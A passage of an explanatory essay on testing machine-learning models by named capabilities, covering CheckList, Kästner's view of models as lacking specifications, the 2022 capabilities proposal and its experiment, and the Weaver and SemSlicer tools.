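# Christian Kästner and Colleagues on Testing Machine-Learning Models by Capability

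## Two ideas from 2020: behavioral tests and models without specifications

Capability testing judges a machine-learning model, a program whose rules come from training data, by a list of named behaviors that people expect of it. Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued for it in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, a paper posted in November 2022: Chenyang Yang, Christian Kästner and Tongshuang Wu of the School of Computer Science, and Rachel Brower-Sinning and Grace Lewis of the Software Engineering Institute. The paper calls each expected behavior a capability. Its main example is a pedestrian detector for an automated vehicle, which should recognize people in wheelchairs. The proposal combines CheckList, a method for testing language models that Wu co-developed in 2020, with Kästner's argument from the same year about why nobody can say exactly what a correct model would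 do.

### What an accuracy figure hides

Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of their data before training, running the trained model on that part and measuring the share of answers it gets right. This share, called aggregate accuracy, weights every example equally. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two pedestrian detectors on 1,000 street images, 20 of which show a wheelchair user.

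| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 20 wheelchair images | 12 | 2 |
| Errors on the other 980 images | 38 | 58 |
| Aggregate accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Failure rate on wheelchair images | 60% | 10% |

A buyer who chooses by accuracy will pick A, which misses six times as many wheelchair users. Wheelchair images make up 2% of the set, so a detector could miss them all and still score 98%. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on building products around models, gives a more extreme example from medicine. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but detects no cases.

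Besides the problem of rare groups, test data usually share the quirks of the training data. Kästner describes cancer models that learned to use the scanner's ID number, which appears in every scan. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too sick to move, so the number helps predict cancer. Using it raises accuracy on test scans from the same source, but may be worthless at a hospital with other equipment.

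### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took their remedy from behavioral testing, a long-standing practice in software engineering. Testers give a program inputs chosen to probe one function and look only at the outputs, not the code. Their method, CheckList, comes with a software tool and applies this kind of testing to models that process language.

The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities. The paper offers ten to start from: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency. Users should add other capabilities that their task requires.

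The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known answers, modeled on the unit test, a small check that programmers write for a single function. For example, a sentiment model, which sorts text into positive, negative or neutral, should not call "The food is not poor" negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction. Replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline, for instance, should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect is known at least in direction. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

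If *f(x)* is the sentiment score of a text *x* and *g(x)* is the altered text, an invariance test requires *f(g(x))* to stay close to *f(x)*. The directional test with the insult requires *f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) + 0.1*, since Ribeiro and colleagues allow small changes. Neither test requires knowing the right answer for *x*, so testers can run both on large amounts of unlabeled text, such as real tweets to airlines. However, a model that answers "neutral" to everything passes every invariance test, so testers need a minimum functionality test to catch it.

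Sentences with known answers come mostly from templates. For the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", the tester lists fillers for each slot, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food" and "flight" for the third. The tool then generates every combination. Ten fillers per slot give 1,000 sentences, all negative because each one negates a positive verb. The tool also uses a language model to suggest fillers, so the tester doesn't have to think of them all. Given "I really ___ the flight", the model suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists for reuse.

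In November 2019 the researchers ran tests of this kind on sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after further training on movie reviews. The table gives the failure rate, the percentage of cases each model got wrong in each test.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
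| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it.") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Swapped place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These figures describe models from 2019, not current systems. Even for those models they need careful reading, because the researchers chose to print tests with high failure rates, and the templates produce constructed sentences that may be rare in a customer's actual mail. The figures do show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still fail badly and systematically. BERT was 92.7% accurate on the movie-review benchmark and 91.5% accurate on the reviews in it that contained a negation, so even a separate score for those reviews would not have revealed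 the problem. Real reviews containing "not" presumably have plenty of other words that indicate the verdict, which the template leaves out.

The same pattern turned up in other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa beat the human score on a benchmark of question pairs from the website Quora, where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Yet both failed on about 78% of pairs in which an added modifier changed the meaning, such as whether a man is a photographer and whether he is an accredited photographer. A larger BERT model, which answered questions about short passages, had to name the doctor after reading sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is." It wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of cases. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman in only 3.2%. For "secretary," it wrongly picked the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%.

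Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether other people could find such failures with their method. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service, which already had benchmarks for negation and emojis and had long been fixing problems that customers reported. The team thought of about 30 tests, and there was time to build about 20. Several tested things the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implicit negation in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and said it would adopt the method. The case study is encouraging, but the researchers helped write the tests, and there was no comparison team that spent the same time looking for bugs another way.

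A second study did compare groups. Eighteen people with at least intermediate training in language processing, all but one new to the Quora task, had two hours to test BERT on it. A third got no further help, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list plus templates. The unaided group wrote an average of 5.8 tests each, against 10.2 with the list and 13.5 with the list and templates. Participants rated the severity of the failures they found on a five-point scale. The average number worth fixing (three points or more) was 2.2 in the unaided group, 5.5 with the list, and 6.2 with the list and templates. Ribeiro and colleagues summarize these results in their abstract as twice as many tests and almost three times as many bugs.

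With only six people per group, the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the list of capabilities seems to have mattered more than the templates. Most of the extra bugs came with the list alone, which was a page of short descriptions. Templates raised the number of sentences per test from about 5 to about 198 but added little to the number of serious bugs in this small sample. Unaided participants rarely tested anything beyond typos, vocabulary and synonyms. Participants who had the list also tested negation, time and coreference, where the model failed.

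### Models without specifications

The CheckList paper calls the problems its tests find "bugs". Kästner (also spelled Kaestner) advises against using that word for models. He gave his reasons in two 2020 sources, the lecture slides *Model Quality* and the essay "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering". In the slides, he calls the idea "my pet theory". The textbook develops it at length.

Kästner begins with the specification, a statement of what a piece of software must do, and compares two functions. The first computes a tax deduction from a person's income and expenses, and its description points to the section of the US tax code that gives the rule. A programmer can write the function from that description, and a colleague can use it without reading the code. A tester can work out the correct deduction for any taxpayer and compare it with the function's output. The second function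 takes an audio file and returns the text spoken in it. Its description states little beyond the purpose, leaving open how to handle a mumbled word or a false start and how many mistakes are too many. The acceptable number of mistakes depends on the use, since an error in the captions of a conference talk is a nuisance, while a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record can do serious harm.

Where a written rule exists, one wrong output is enough to show that a program is faulty. Kästner's example is a function that returns the date after a given date. Nobody would accept one that was right for 99% of dates. But a cancer model that misreads one scan may be excellent, and a test suite that required the right answer for every patient would reject every model. The difference comes from the lack of a written rule and has little to do with chance. Most trained models return the same output each time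 for the same input, so a tester cannot average the error away by repeating the test. Kästner adds that people use machine learning because they lack such a rule, and that if they could write down how to turn sound into text, they would program it.

He connects this with two kinds of reasoning. Programming is deductive, applying general rules to particular cases. Given the rules of the calendar, the day after April 30 has to be May 1. Machine learning infers rules from cases by induction, so a pattern that held in a million examples may fail in the next one. Scientists have long worked with this limitation. Newton's laws give wrong answers near the speed of light, but engineers still use them because they know roughly where the laws stop working. Kästner wants developers to treat models the same way, asking whether a model fits its purpose and for which inputs.

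Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program, or the specification itself, meets users' needs. If a customer needs dates in the Hebrew calendar but the specification calls for Gregorian ones, a function that correctly produces Gregorian dates passes verification and fails validation. A machine-learning model has no specification to check it against, so Kästner treats judging its quality as validation.

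This explains the title of the essay. Requirements engineers interview the people who will use a system, weigh their conflicting wishes and write a specification that suits them as well as possible. Training does a similar job using data instead of interviews, and one can regard the trained model as the resulting specification. Kaestner illustrates this with a tiny model that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A computer can execute these rules correctly, but a requirements engineer would also ask whether anyone should want them, including whether the data were representative and whether the rules meet fairness requirements. This is harder to answer for most models than for a written specification, because most models are not a few readable lines.

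The difference is large, but it is one of degree. Kästner notes that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software, where engineers get by on vague descriptions, conversation and a great deal of testing. Labeled examples are also a kind of specification, though an implicit and partial one. But doubtful cases come up routinely in transcription, whereas for the date function they involve unusual inputs, such as an invalid date.

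### Partial specifications

The two ideas are in tension. A behavioral test requires somebody to state in advance what the output should be, or at least how two outputs should relate, but developers use machine learning for problems where they cannot state this in full.

Kästner's solution is to specify only part of what a model should do. No one can write down the sentiment of every possible sentence, but any English speaker can tell that "The food is not poor" is not a complaint. In 2021 he published an article on this idea, "Rediscovering Unit Testing: Testing Capabilities of ML Models". By 2022 the CheckList paper was required reading in his course, and his slides for that lecture, *Model Quality 2*, describe capabilities as "partial specifications" that carry knowledge of the problem which the training data may lack. The slides suggest several sources of capabilities: the mistakes a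 model has already made, existing theory such as linguistics, requirements such as fairness, and the way human experts do the task, such as how radiologists look for cancer.

A tester can conclude much less from a partial specification than from a full one. For the date function, a tester can go through the rules for month lengths and leap years and know when the list of cases is complete. A list of capabilities can't be completed in this way, so a model that passes every test on it may still fail at something nobody thought to include. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about their own fairness tests. The commercial models correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but the researchers concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such a simple check.

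The partial statements can also be wrong, or at least disputable. One example in Kästner's textbook is a rule that negation swaps sentiment in sentences of the form "A is B". On a scale from 0 to 1, a sentence that scores *s* should score *1 − s* once "is" becomes "is not". CheckList is less strict and accepts either a positive or a neutral result for a negated complaint. Suppose a model gives "The food is poor" a score of 0.1 and "The food is not poor" a score of 0.6. The model fails Kästner's rule, which requires 0.9, but passes CheckList's test, because the researchers counted scores between one third and two thirds from BERT and RoBERTa as neutral. CheckList's test is probably better here, because "not poor" is less positive than "poor" is negative. But that is a judgment about what people mean and need, so individual tests need validation too.

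Developers who test by capability still have to tolerate some errors. In ordinary software, a single violation of a stated rule is a bug, but testing a model gives a failure rate, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable for the product. Two models can also be equally accurate on the usual test data even though one has learned something like the intended concept and the other relies on a shortcut such as the scanner's number. Kästner thinks that capability tests, besides finding faults, might tell such models apart and so help developers pick the one that will work better on data unlike its training data.

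## The 2022 proposal: capabilities as specifications for a model

By 2022 researchers had many separate ways of evaluating models beyond accuracy. Some tested whether a model still worked despite typos or bad weather, some compared its errors across groups of people, and others checked whether it relied on shortcuts such as the scanner's ID number. Yang and colleagues thought that researchers in these areas used different words for similar ideas, and that it was unclear how a team could use what it learned from testing one model to design the next. They proposed the capability as a common unit and wanted teams to use it beyond testing, from the first discussions of what a model should do to maintenance after release.

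### One error does not condemn a model

Yang and colleagues define a capability, roughly, as "a fine-grained specification of behaviors expected of an ML model". Like an ordinary specification, it describes in general terms how software should behave in some situation, and a tester can turn it into a list of inputs with expected outputs. But Yang and colleagues follow Kästner's essay in not treating a single failed test as a bug. Instead, the tester runs all the tests for a capability and reports the failure rate, which measures how fully the model has that capability.

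The authors call this a "soft lower bound specification". The lower bound is presumably the least that people expect of the model, with the rest of its behavior left open. It is soft because single failures are tolerable and only a systematic shortfall counts. In the earlier example of the two detectors, A's 60% failure rate on wheelchair images is clearly systematic. B's 10% is harder to judge because it comes from only two errors in 20 images. If B's overall error rate of 6% held for every kind of image, it would still make two or more errors on 20 images about a third of the time, so this test can't establish whether B has a problem with wheelchairs. Judging a failure rate requires a reasonable number of test cases, which are hardest to find for rare situations.

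### From a named behavior to test cases

Turning a capability into concrete test examples is called instantiation. Yang and colleagues list four ways to do it and illustrate three of them with the pedestrian detector.

The easiest method is usually slicing, which picks out existing test examples that share a property. To check that a detector finds pedestrians of all ages, a tester divides the test images by the pedestrian's age and computes a failure rate for each group. Slicing only works for properties that appear in the data, so a dataset without wheelchair users can't be used to test whether the detector finds them.

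A tester can also transform existing examples. Adding rain to photographs taken on sunny days tests whether a detector is robust to extreme weather. The pedestrians stay where they were, so the new images can keep the old labels. But the artificial rain may differ from real rain in a way that affects the detector.

The third way is to use templates, as CheckList does to generate sentences. The authors give no pedestrian example, but a driving simulator could similarly combine a figure from one list with a street from another and lighting from a third.

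The last of the four methods is to collect new data, perhaps with paid crowd workers. The authors suggest this for pedestrians in wheelchairs. It tends to cost the most, but it is the only method that adds real scenes the original data lacked.

### Robustness, fairness and spurious cues

Yang and colleagues argue that several qualities that researchers usually study separately can be described as capabilities. Robustness to weather becomes the capability of detecting pedestrians in the rain, and fairness becomes the capability of detecting pedestrians of all ages. A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as the grass in pictures of cows. They describe a model that relies on the grass as lacking the capability of ignoring the background.

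The restatement works better for some qualities than for others. Fairness depends on comparing groups, so a fairness capability needs a failure rate for each group and a limit on the acceptable gap between them. A detector that misses 8% of children and 2% of adults may be unfair even if each rate would be acceptable alone, while one that misses 30% of each group treats them equally but misses too many people to be useful. With spurious cues, a high failure rate on pictures of cows at the beach shows that something about those pictures causes errors. To attribute the errors to the background, a tester needs pairs of pictures that differ only in background.

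So teams still need the specific measures that each field has developed, but the common format lets them keep all their expectations in one list, which people who don't build models can also read and dispute. Kästner and his colleagues borrow the term "boundary object" for this, meaning something that groups with different expertise can share even though each uses it in its own way.

### Who would use it

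Four invented scenarios illustrate the uses. In the one about external quality assurance, Carolyn works on a team that used to test ordinary software. She now has to evaluate a fraud-detection model built by outside contractors, and without a specification she doesn't know what to do beyond measuring accuracy. Her team has a list of capabilities from fraud models it assessed earlier. She builds a test suite for each one, then looks through production data and past mistakes for capabilities missing from the list. She reports the results for each suite and the model's main weaknesses. For instance, if one capability was detecting thieves who split a large sum into many small payments, she could report that the model misses 40% of such cases, and a bank could act on that.

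Carolyn doesn't need access to the model's code, which suits an outside evaluator. But she depends on the quality of her list, which will be weakest on new kinds of fraud. Contractors who know what is on the list can also train their model to pass.

In the debugging scenario, Alice, a data scientist, sorts a chatbot's mistakes into capabilities such as numerical reasoning, then uses the resulting tests both to train the next version and to evaluate it. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained language models on behavioral tests for three tasks and held back some behaviors to see whether the gains carried over. The models improved a great deal on the behaviors they had trained on, but could get worse on the held-back behaviors and on ordinary data. Some learned shortcuts that passed the tests but failed catastrophically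 elsewhere. Mixing ordinary examples into the training prevented this and also raised scores on the held-back behaviors. Alice would be wise to do the same and to keep a few capabilities out of training.

In the collaboration scenario, Bob can't show his contractors the classified satellite images on which their model fails, but he can name the missing capabilities and build tests for them from public images. In the maintenance scenario, Dan reruns a set of capability tests on each new version of a filter for toxic posts, and reads recent posts to see what tests to add.

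### The experiment

The scenarios are stories, so readers need not take them as evidence. But Yang and colleagues tested one narrower claim, that capability scores help predict how well a model will do on out-of-distribution data.

Their design resembles an earlier experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which showed that models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ enormously in a specific behavior. The researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further for a particular task) 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when they had to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the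 doctor.

Yang and colleagues asked whether such differences predict anything. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, again varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The sentiment models had similar accuracy on home and kitchen reviews, but their accuracy differed on reviews from ten other domains, such as movies and TV.

Yang and colleagues took their capabilities from *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* by Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019). Barnes and colleagues had run four sentiment models on six datasets, collected the 836 sentences that all four got wrong, and labeled by hand what made each one difficult. Yang and colleagues used keywords instead of hand labeling. For each capability, they made a slice of the reviews in their validation data (labeled examples kept out of training) that contained one of its keywords.

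| Capability | Some of the keywords | Share of validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | not, n't | 51.6% |
| Negation, second version | no, never, nobody | 18.7% |
| Shifter (a verb that reverses sentiment) | refuse, deny, miss | 4.5% |
| Modality (what might have been) | would have, should have | 3.6% |
| Comparative | better, worse, than | 16.6% |
| Mixed (praise along with complaint) | but, however, despite | 36.4% |
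| Reducer | kind of, a little, somewhat | 14.1% |
| Amplifier | really, very, extremely | 48.8% |

For each of the ten domains, the researchers then fitted a linear model, a formula of this form:

*accuracy in the new domain = a + b × (home-and-kitchen accuracy) + c₁ × (first capability score) + c₂ × (second capability score) + …*

They compared the fit with and without the capability scores. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in new-domain accuracy among the 100 models that the formula accounts for. It has a flaw for this purpose, because adding a variable never lowers it, even if the variable is a column of random numbers. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

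*adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of models and *p* the number of variables. Suppose home-and-kitchen accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.20, and adding eight capability scores raises it to 0.25. With 100 models, adjusted R² falls from 0.19 to 0.175, so the improvement in fit is too small to justify the eight extra variables.

In five of the ten domains, adding the capability scores raised adjusted R² significantly. When the researchers replaced the capability scores with accuracy on random subsets of the data or with random noise, neither gave a similar gain. They also estimated how far each domain was from home and kitchen reviews, using a standard measure based on how easily a classifier can tell two sets of text apart. The gain from the capability scores tended to be larger in more distant domains.

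### How much the result supports

Yang and colleagues call performance on capability tests "a strong signal" of how well a model generalizes, and in the next sentence call even fairly generic capabilities "somewhat helpful" for predicting it. The second description fits better because half the domains showed no significant gain. Still, the result is probably not luck, since the researchers found a gain in five out of ten domains, and chance would produce a false positive in only about one out of twenty at the usual 5% threshold.

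The researchers caution that broad slices, such as the one for "not", hold so many reviews that they resemble the whole dataset and add little information, while a narrow one such as modality is more distinctive. Some capabilities duplicate each other. Scores on shifters alone improved the prediction in 20% of cases, and adding modality improved it further in 40%. The researchers say they chose the capabilities without a particular target domain in mind, and abandoned other methods of finding and instantiating them because these took much more manual work. They also found that capabilities can conflict, so a model that does better on one may generalize worse.

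That last point matters because R² measures only how closely the formula fits, so a domain counts as a success even if models with higher capability scores did worse there. To learn the direction, the researchers needed each model's accuracy in the new domain, and they fitted a separate formula for each domain. They suggest that capabilities would be particularly helpful in cases like Bob's, where the contractors can't see the real data. But without that data, Bob's contractors couldn't fit the formula, so they wouldn't know how much weight to give each score or, in some cases, whether a high score predicted higher or lower accuracy.

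A later paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), outlines a way around this problem. Evaluators rate how much of each of several named abilities a task item requires, and estimate a language model's level on each ability. They could then use these ratings and estimates to predict how the model will do on items with a combination of demands it has never faced.

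The keywords also select sentences that don't test the capability. The review "I did not expect it so soon, and I love it" contains "not", but a model can classify it correctly while ignoring the negation. Barnes and colleagues found that the negation had no bearing on the sentiment in 80% of the sentences with a negation that models classified correctly, and in 25% of those they got wrong. The slice for "not" therefore mostly measures something other than negation. Keywords also restrict which capabilities a tester can choose. Idioms caused more of the errors in the 2019 collection than negation did (132 sentences against 97), but no short list of words will find them, and they are missing from the experiment.

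The slices also overlap heavily. Their shares add up to 194%, so the average review belongs to almost two of them. Long reviews are more likely to contain "not", "but" and "really", so they turn up in several slices, whereas a random subset has the same mix of long and short reviews as the full data. Some of the gain could therefore reflect how well each model handles long reviews rather than negation or modality. Slices of equally long reviews, chosen by words unrelated to sentiment, would have been a harder comparison to beat.

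Because the Amazon models differ only in seed, their home-and-kitchen accuracy may be an easy baseline to improve on. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times on a task of recognizing paraphrases. Test accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but he estimated that the models' true accuracy on such data varied by only 0.21. Most of the apparent difference came from the particular examples in the test set. If the same holds for the Amazon models, the differences in their home-and-kitchen accuracy were mostly noise and could hardly have predicted anything.

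Jordan's work may also explain the pattern with distance. He trained 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in seed and estimated that their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.257 on sketches, which were unlike the training data. Models may differ so little in true accuracy on a domain close to the training data that a test has little to predict. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that a nearby domain leaves little room for improvement. The trend itself is uncertain, though, because it is based on only ten domains.

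Developers more often choose between models that differ in design, size or training data, and in those cases ordinary accuracy is a much better guide. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the well-known finding that, across such varied models, higher accuracy on familiar data usually goes with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. We can't tell from the 2022 experiment whether capability scores would add anything to what accuracy already predicts.

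But the same study is a reason not to give too much weight to the five domains without a gain. Salaudeen and colleagues compared 1,800 models that read chest X-rays. On images from a hospital system absent from the training data, the usual correlation with performance on familiar data held, at 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for images on which it failed, and found 55,000 out of 71,433 for which it was −0.60. On most of the images, the models that looked better on familiar data tended to do worse, and the average hid this. Yang and colleagues judged their capability tests by how well they predicted average accuracy in each domain, the kind of figure they warn against in their proposal. A capability could matter a great deal for one group of reviews and barely affect that average.

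### Four open problems

Yang and colleagues present the experiment as exploratory and end with nine research questions about four problems.

Identifying capabilities comes first. A catalog may cover a common task such as sentiment analysis, but a specialized product needs its own capabilities, and experts or crowd workers must do a lot of work to find them. The authors ask how much of this work software could automate. They also observe that people looking for capabilities rarely use established techniques for finding out what users need, such as those from requirements engineering.

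The next problem is assessing capabilities, which means deciding how specific each one should be and which ones matter most for a given product. Understanding negation is broad and easy to reuse. Handling "hardly" is narrower, and some capabilities apply to only a single product. For example, "cold" is praise for a refrigerator but not for a thermos.

Communicating capabilities is difficult because people describe the same expectation differently. An expert may ask for a model that is "invariant to environmental conditions", while a user wants one that works the same in sun, rain and storms. A shared vocabulary would help them notice that they agree. When they want different things, they need a way to resolve the disagreement, and the authors ask how capabilities could help.

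The remaining problem is instantiation. Researchers had compared the four methods too little to say which one suits which situation, how much work each takes, or whether a combination works better. The authors themselves used keywords, a method they knew was crude, because the alternatives took too long. In 2023 and 2024, members of the group built Weaver for finding capabilities and SemSlicer for building slices without keywords, both to reduce this work.

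## Finding what to test and building the tests, 2023 and 2024

CheckList helps a tester write tests for a capability once somebody has named it. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presented Weaver, a tool that helps testers identify capabilities to test. All five people who wrote the 2022 proposal worked on it. The approach follows ordinary software engineering, in which every test should trace back to a requirement and every requirement should have tests. People who test machine-learning models more often rely on intuition or on mistakes they have already seen, so they keep testing for problems similar to those they know about. Someone testing a toxicity filter might write dozens of tests for racist insults and never think of misinformation as a form of abuse.

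### How Weaver suggests concepts

The tester types a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then sends a language model (OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the paper) short requests based on 25 relations from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. These include requests for types of online toxicity, the motivations behind it, its consequences, and the people who oppose it. The answers become new concepts linked to the seed, and Weaver repeats the requests for each of them. This takes about 30 seconds and produces two layers with around 500 concepts. Only the relations come from ConceptNet, so the tool can cover subjects that the database lacks.

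Nobody wants to read 500 suggestions, so Weaver first shows ten. They should be relevant to the seed but different from each other, which Yang and colleagues express as a choice of the set *G′* of *k* concepts that maximizes

*w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′)*

Here *w_E* is the sum of the distances in meaning between all pairs of concepts in the set, and *w_V* is the sum of the concepts' relevance scores. The positive number *α* sets how much relevance counts. The distances come from a model that turns phrases into lists of numbers. The relevance scores come from GPT-2, an older language model, which estimates how natural it is to write that the concept often occurs in the context of the seed.

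There are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten concepts out of 500, so Weaver uses a shortcut called greedy peeling. For each concept, it adds the concept's relevance to its distances from all the others. It then removes the concept with the lowest total and repeats the process until ten are left. In this invented example, the seed is climate change, *α* is 1, and Weaver reduces three concepts to two.

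| Concept | Relevance | Distances to the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sea level | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Warmer sea surface | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Waste management | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 2.1 |

The program drops the concept of a warmer sea surface because it nearly repeats the rising sea level, even though it is more relevant than waste management. Greedy peeling never restores a concept it has removed, so it can miss the best set, but that matters little for a list of suggestions.

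The ten concepts appear as branches of a tree. The tester can open a branch to see more specific concepts, ask for more suggestions, delete some, add others by hand, and mark the ones worth testing.

### AdaTest and the pull of known failures

Weaver includes a version of AdaTest for writing the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which gives a language model a few existing tests on a topic, usually seven, and has it write more like them. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the model being tested and lists the most likely failures first. The tester keeps the valid tests, which go into the next request to the language model.

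In this way, one user moved step by step toward a failure in a sentiment model. The model gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive, a similar complaint about pizza 0.28, one about escargot 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 0.94. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface that only displayed the model's predictions as they typed.

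Searching for failures this way is efficient, but it tends to keep testers in one area. AdaTest can also suggest new topics, but in the original interface users had to switch to topic suggestions. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, showed topic suggestions in a separate part of the screen and added a visible tree of topics. Weaver goes further by generating a broad map before the tester has found any failures.

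### More concepts, but no more failures

Yang and colleagues checked how complete these maps are by comparing them with concepts that people had identified for four tasks. Two of the tasks were stance detection, in which a model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral toward something. Recall is the percentage of the people's concepts that Weaver also generated. Precision is the percentage of links between concepts, in a sample of 50 links per task, that the researchers judged valid.

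| Task | People's concepts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 101 | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| Pedestrian detection | 146 | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Stance on feminism | 145 | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Stance on climate change | 185 | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Average | 144 | 90.6% | 80.5% |

The recall is impressive, but it was measured on the full map, most of which a tester doesn't see at first. A valid link also may not lead to anything worth testing. Weaver tended to miss very specific concepts, such as old photos in memes, and combinations of concepts, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. A tester could often reach both kinds from a broader concept on the map.

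The researchers then asked 20 graduate students to test the 2023 version of ChatGPT on the two stance tasks. Each student did one task with Weaver and the other with the same interface but no suggested concepts. AdaTest suggested test sentences both times, and the researchers varied the order of tasks and tools. The students had 25 minutes to test and another 5 to pick concepts for future testing.

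With Weaver, students identified 57.6% more concepts. To see whether these were variations on a few ideas, the researchers grouped all the students' concepts by similarity into 41 clusters for feminism and 46 for climate change. With Weaver, students' concepts covered 47.7% more clusters. Both differences were statistically significant, though some of the gain may be due to convenience, since ticking a suggestion is easier than thinking of a concept and typing it in.

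However, students found about 11 failing tests each, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues argue that in a short session, finding failures is largely independent of exploring concepts. They predict that Weaver users would find more failures in a longer session because the other students would run out of ideas. The study offers some support for this, since students without Weaver increasingly came up with concepts in clusters they had already covered, and the gap between them and Weaver users widened during the session. But nobody ran a longer session, and the prediction assumes that the extra concepts lead to failures about as often as the obvious ones.

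The number of failures may also be the wrong measure. Eleven failures might reveal six weaknesses or only one, depending on how many themes they cover. Yang and colleagues report how many failures the students found but not how many concepts these came from, so it's unclear from the study whether Weaver exposes more weaknesses. In a survey afterwards, 76% of students agreed that Weaver helped them find more diverse bugs, but this is only their impression.

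Weaver also introduced a bias. When testing the feminism model, its users explored violence much more than the unaided students did, but they rarely explored women in science and engineering, which the unaided students often thought of. The researchers suspect that Weaver's suggestions anchored its users. A better language model might produce a better map without solving this, because the suggestions could still anchor testers. Having testers write down their own ideas before they open the tree might help.

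In two case studies, practitioners used Weaver on products they were building, with the researchers on hand for about three hours each. One was developing a tool that explains unfamiliar code. The first seed, about the challenges of summarizing code, produced only generic suggestions. The practitioner got much better ones after narrowing the seed to the trouble novice programmers have with data-visualization code, and said this was the first time they had stated the product's goal explicitly. The other practitioner, who was turning transcripts into instructions, found that the model always kept the original order of events, even when the steps needed rearranging. Neither had a suitable dataset to slice, so a list of concepts was especially useful to them.

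### Slices chosen by meaning

When a dataset does exist, testers need to find the examples relevant to a capability. The 2022 experiment used keywords for this. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Chenyang Yang, Yining Hong, Grace Lewis, Tongshuang Wu and Christian Kästner replaced keywords with SemSlicer, a tool that runs each text through a language model.

They first looked at how people slice data in practice. In the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, they found 17 criteria for slicing, such as text length, language, or whether a program uses a certain library. Almost all relied on existing labels or a few lines of code. But they judged that 32 of 41 CheckList tests would be hard to turn into slices with code.

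A single keyword can miss most of the relevant examples, even for a simple topic. In a set of hotel reviews, the word "location" picked out only 5.9% of the reviews about location. The researchers read 30% of those reviews and added terms such as "walk", "near" and "neighborhood", which raised the share to 65%.

A SemSlicer user supplies a dataset and a criterion in words. The tool turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, either with the template "Is the text related to …?" or by having a language model write one, which a person can edit. It can then choose eight texts from the dataset as examples and have a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo in the paper, answer the question for them. A smaller and cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, uses the question and any examples to classify every text in the dataset. The texts for which it answers yes form the slice.

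Yang and colleagues tried nine setups on 26 slices whose correct contents they knew. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of the slice that belongs there, and recall *R*, the share of the right texts that the slice includes:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

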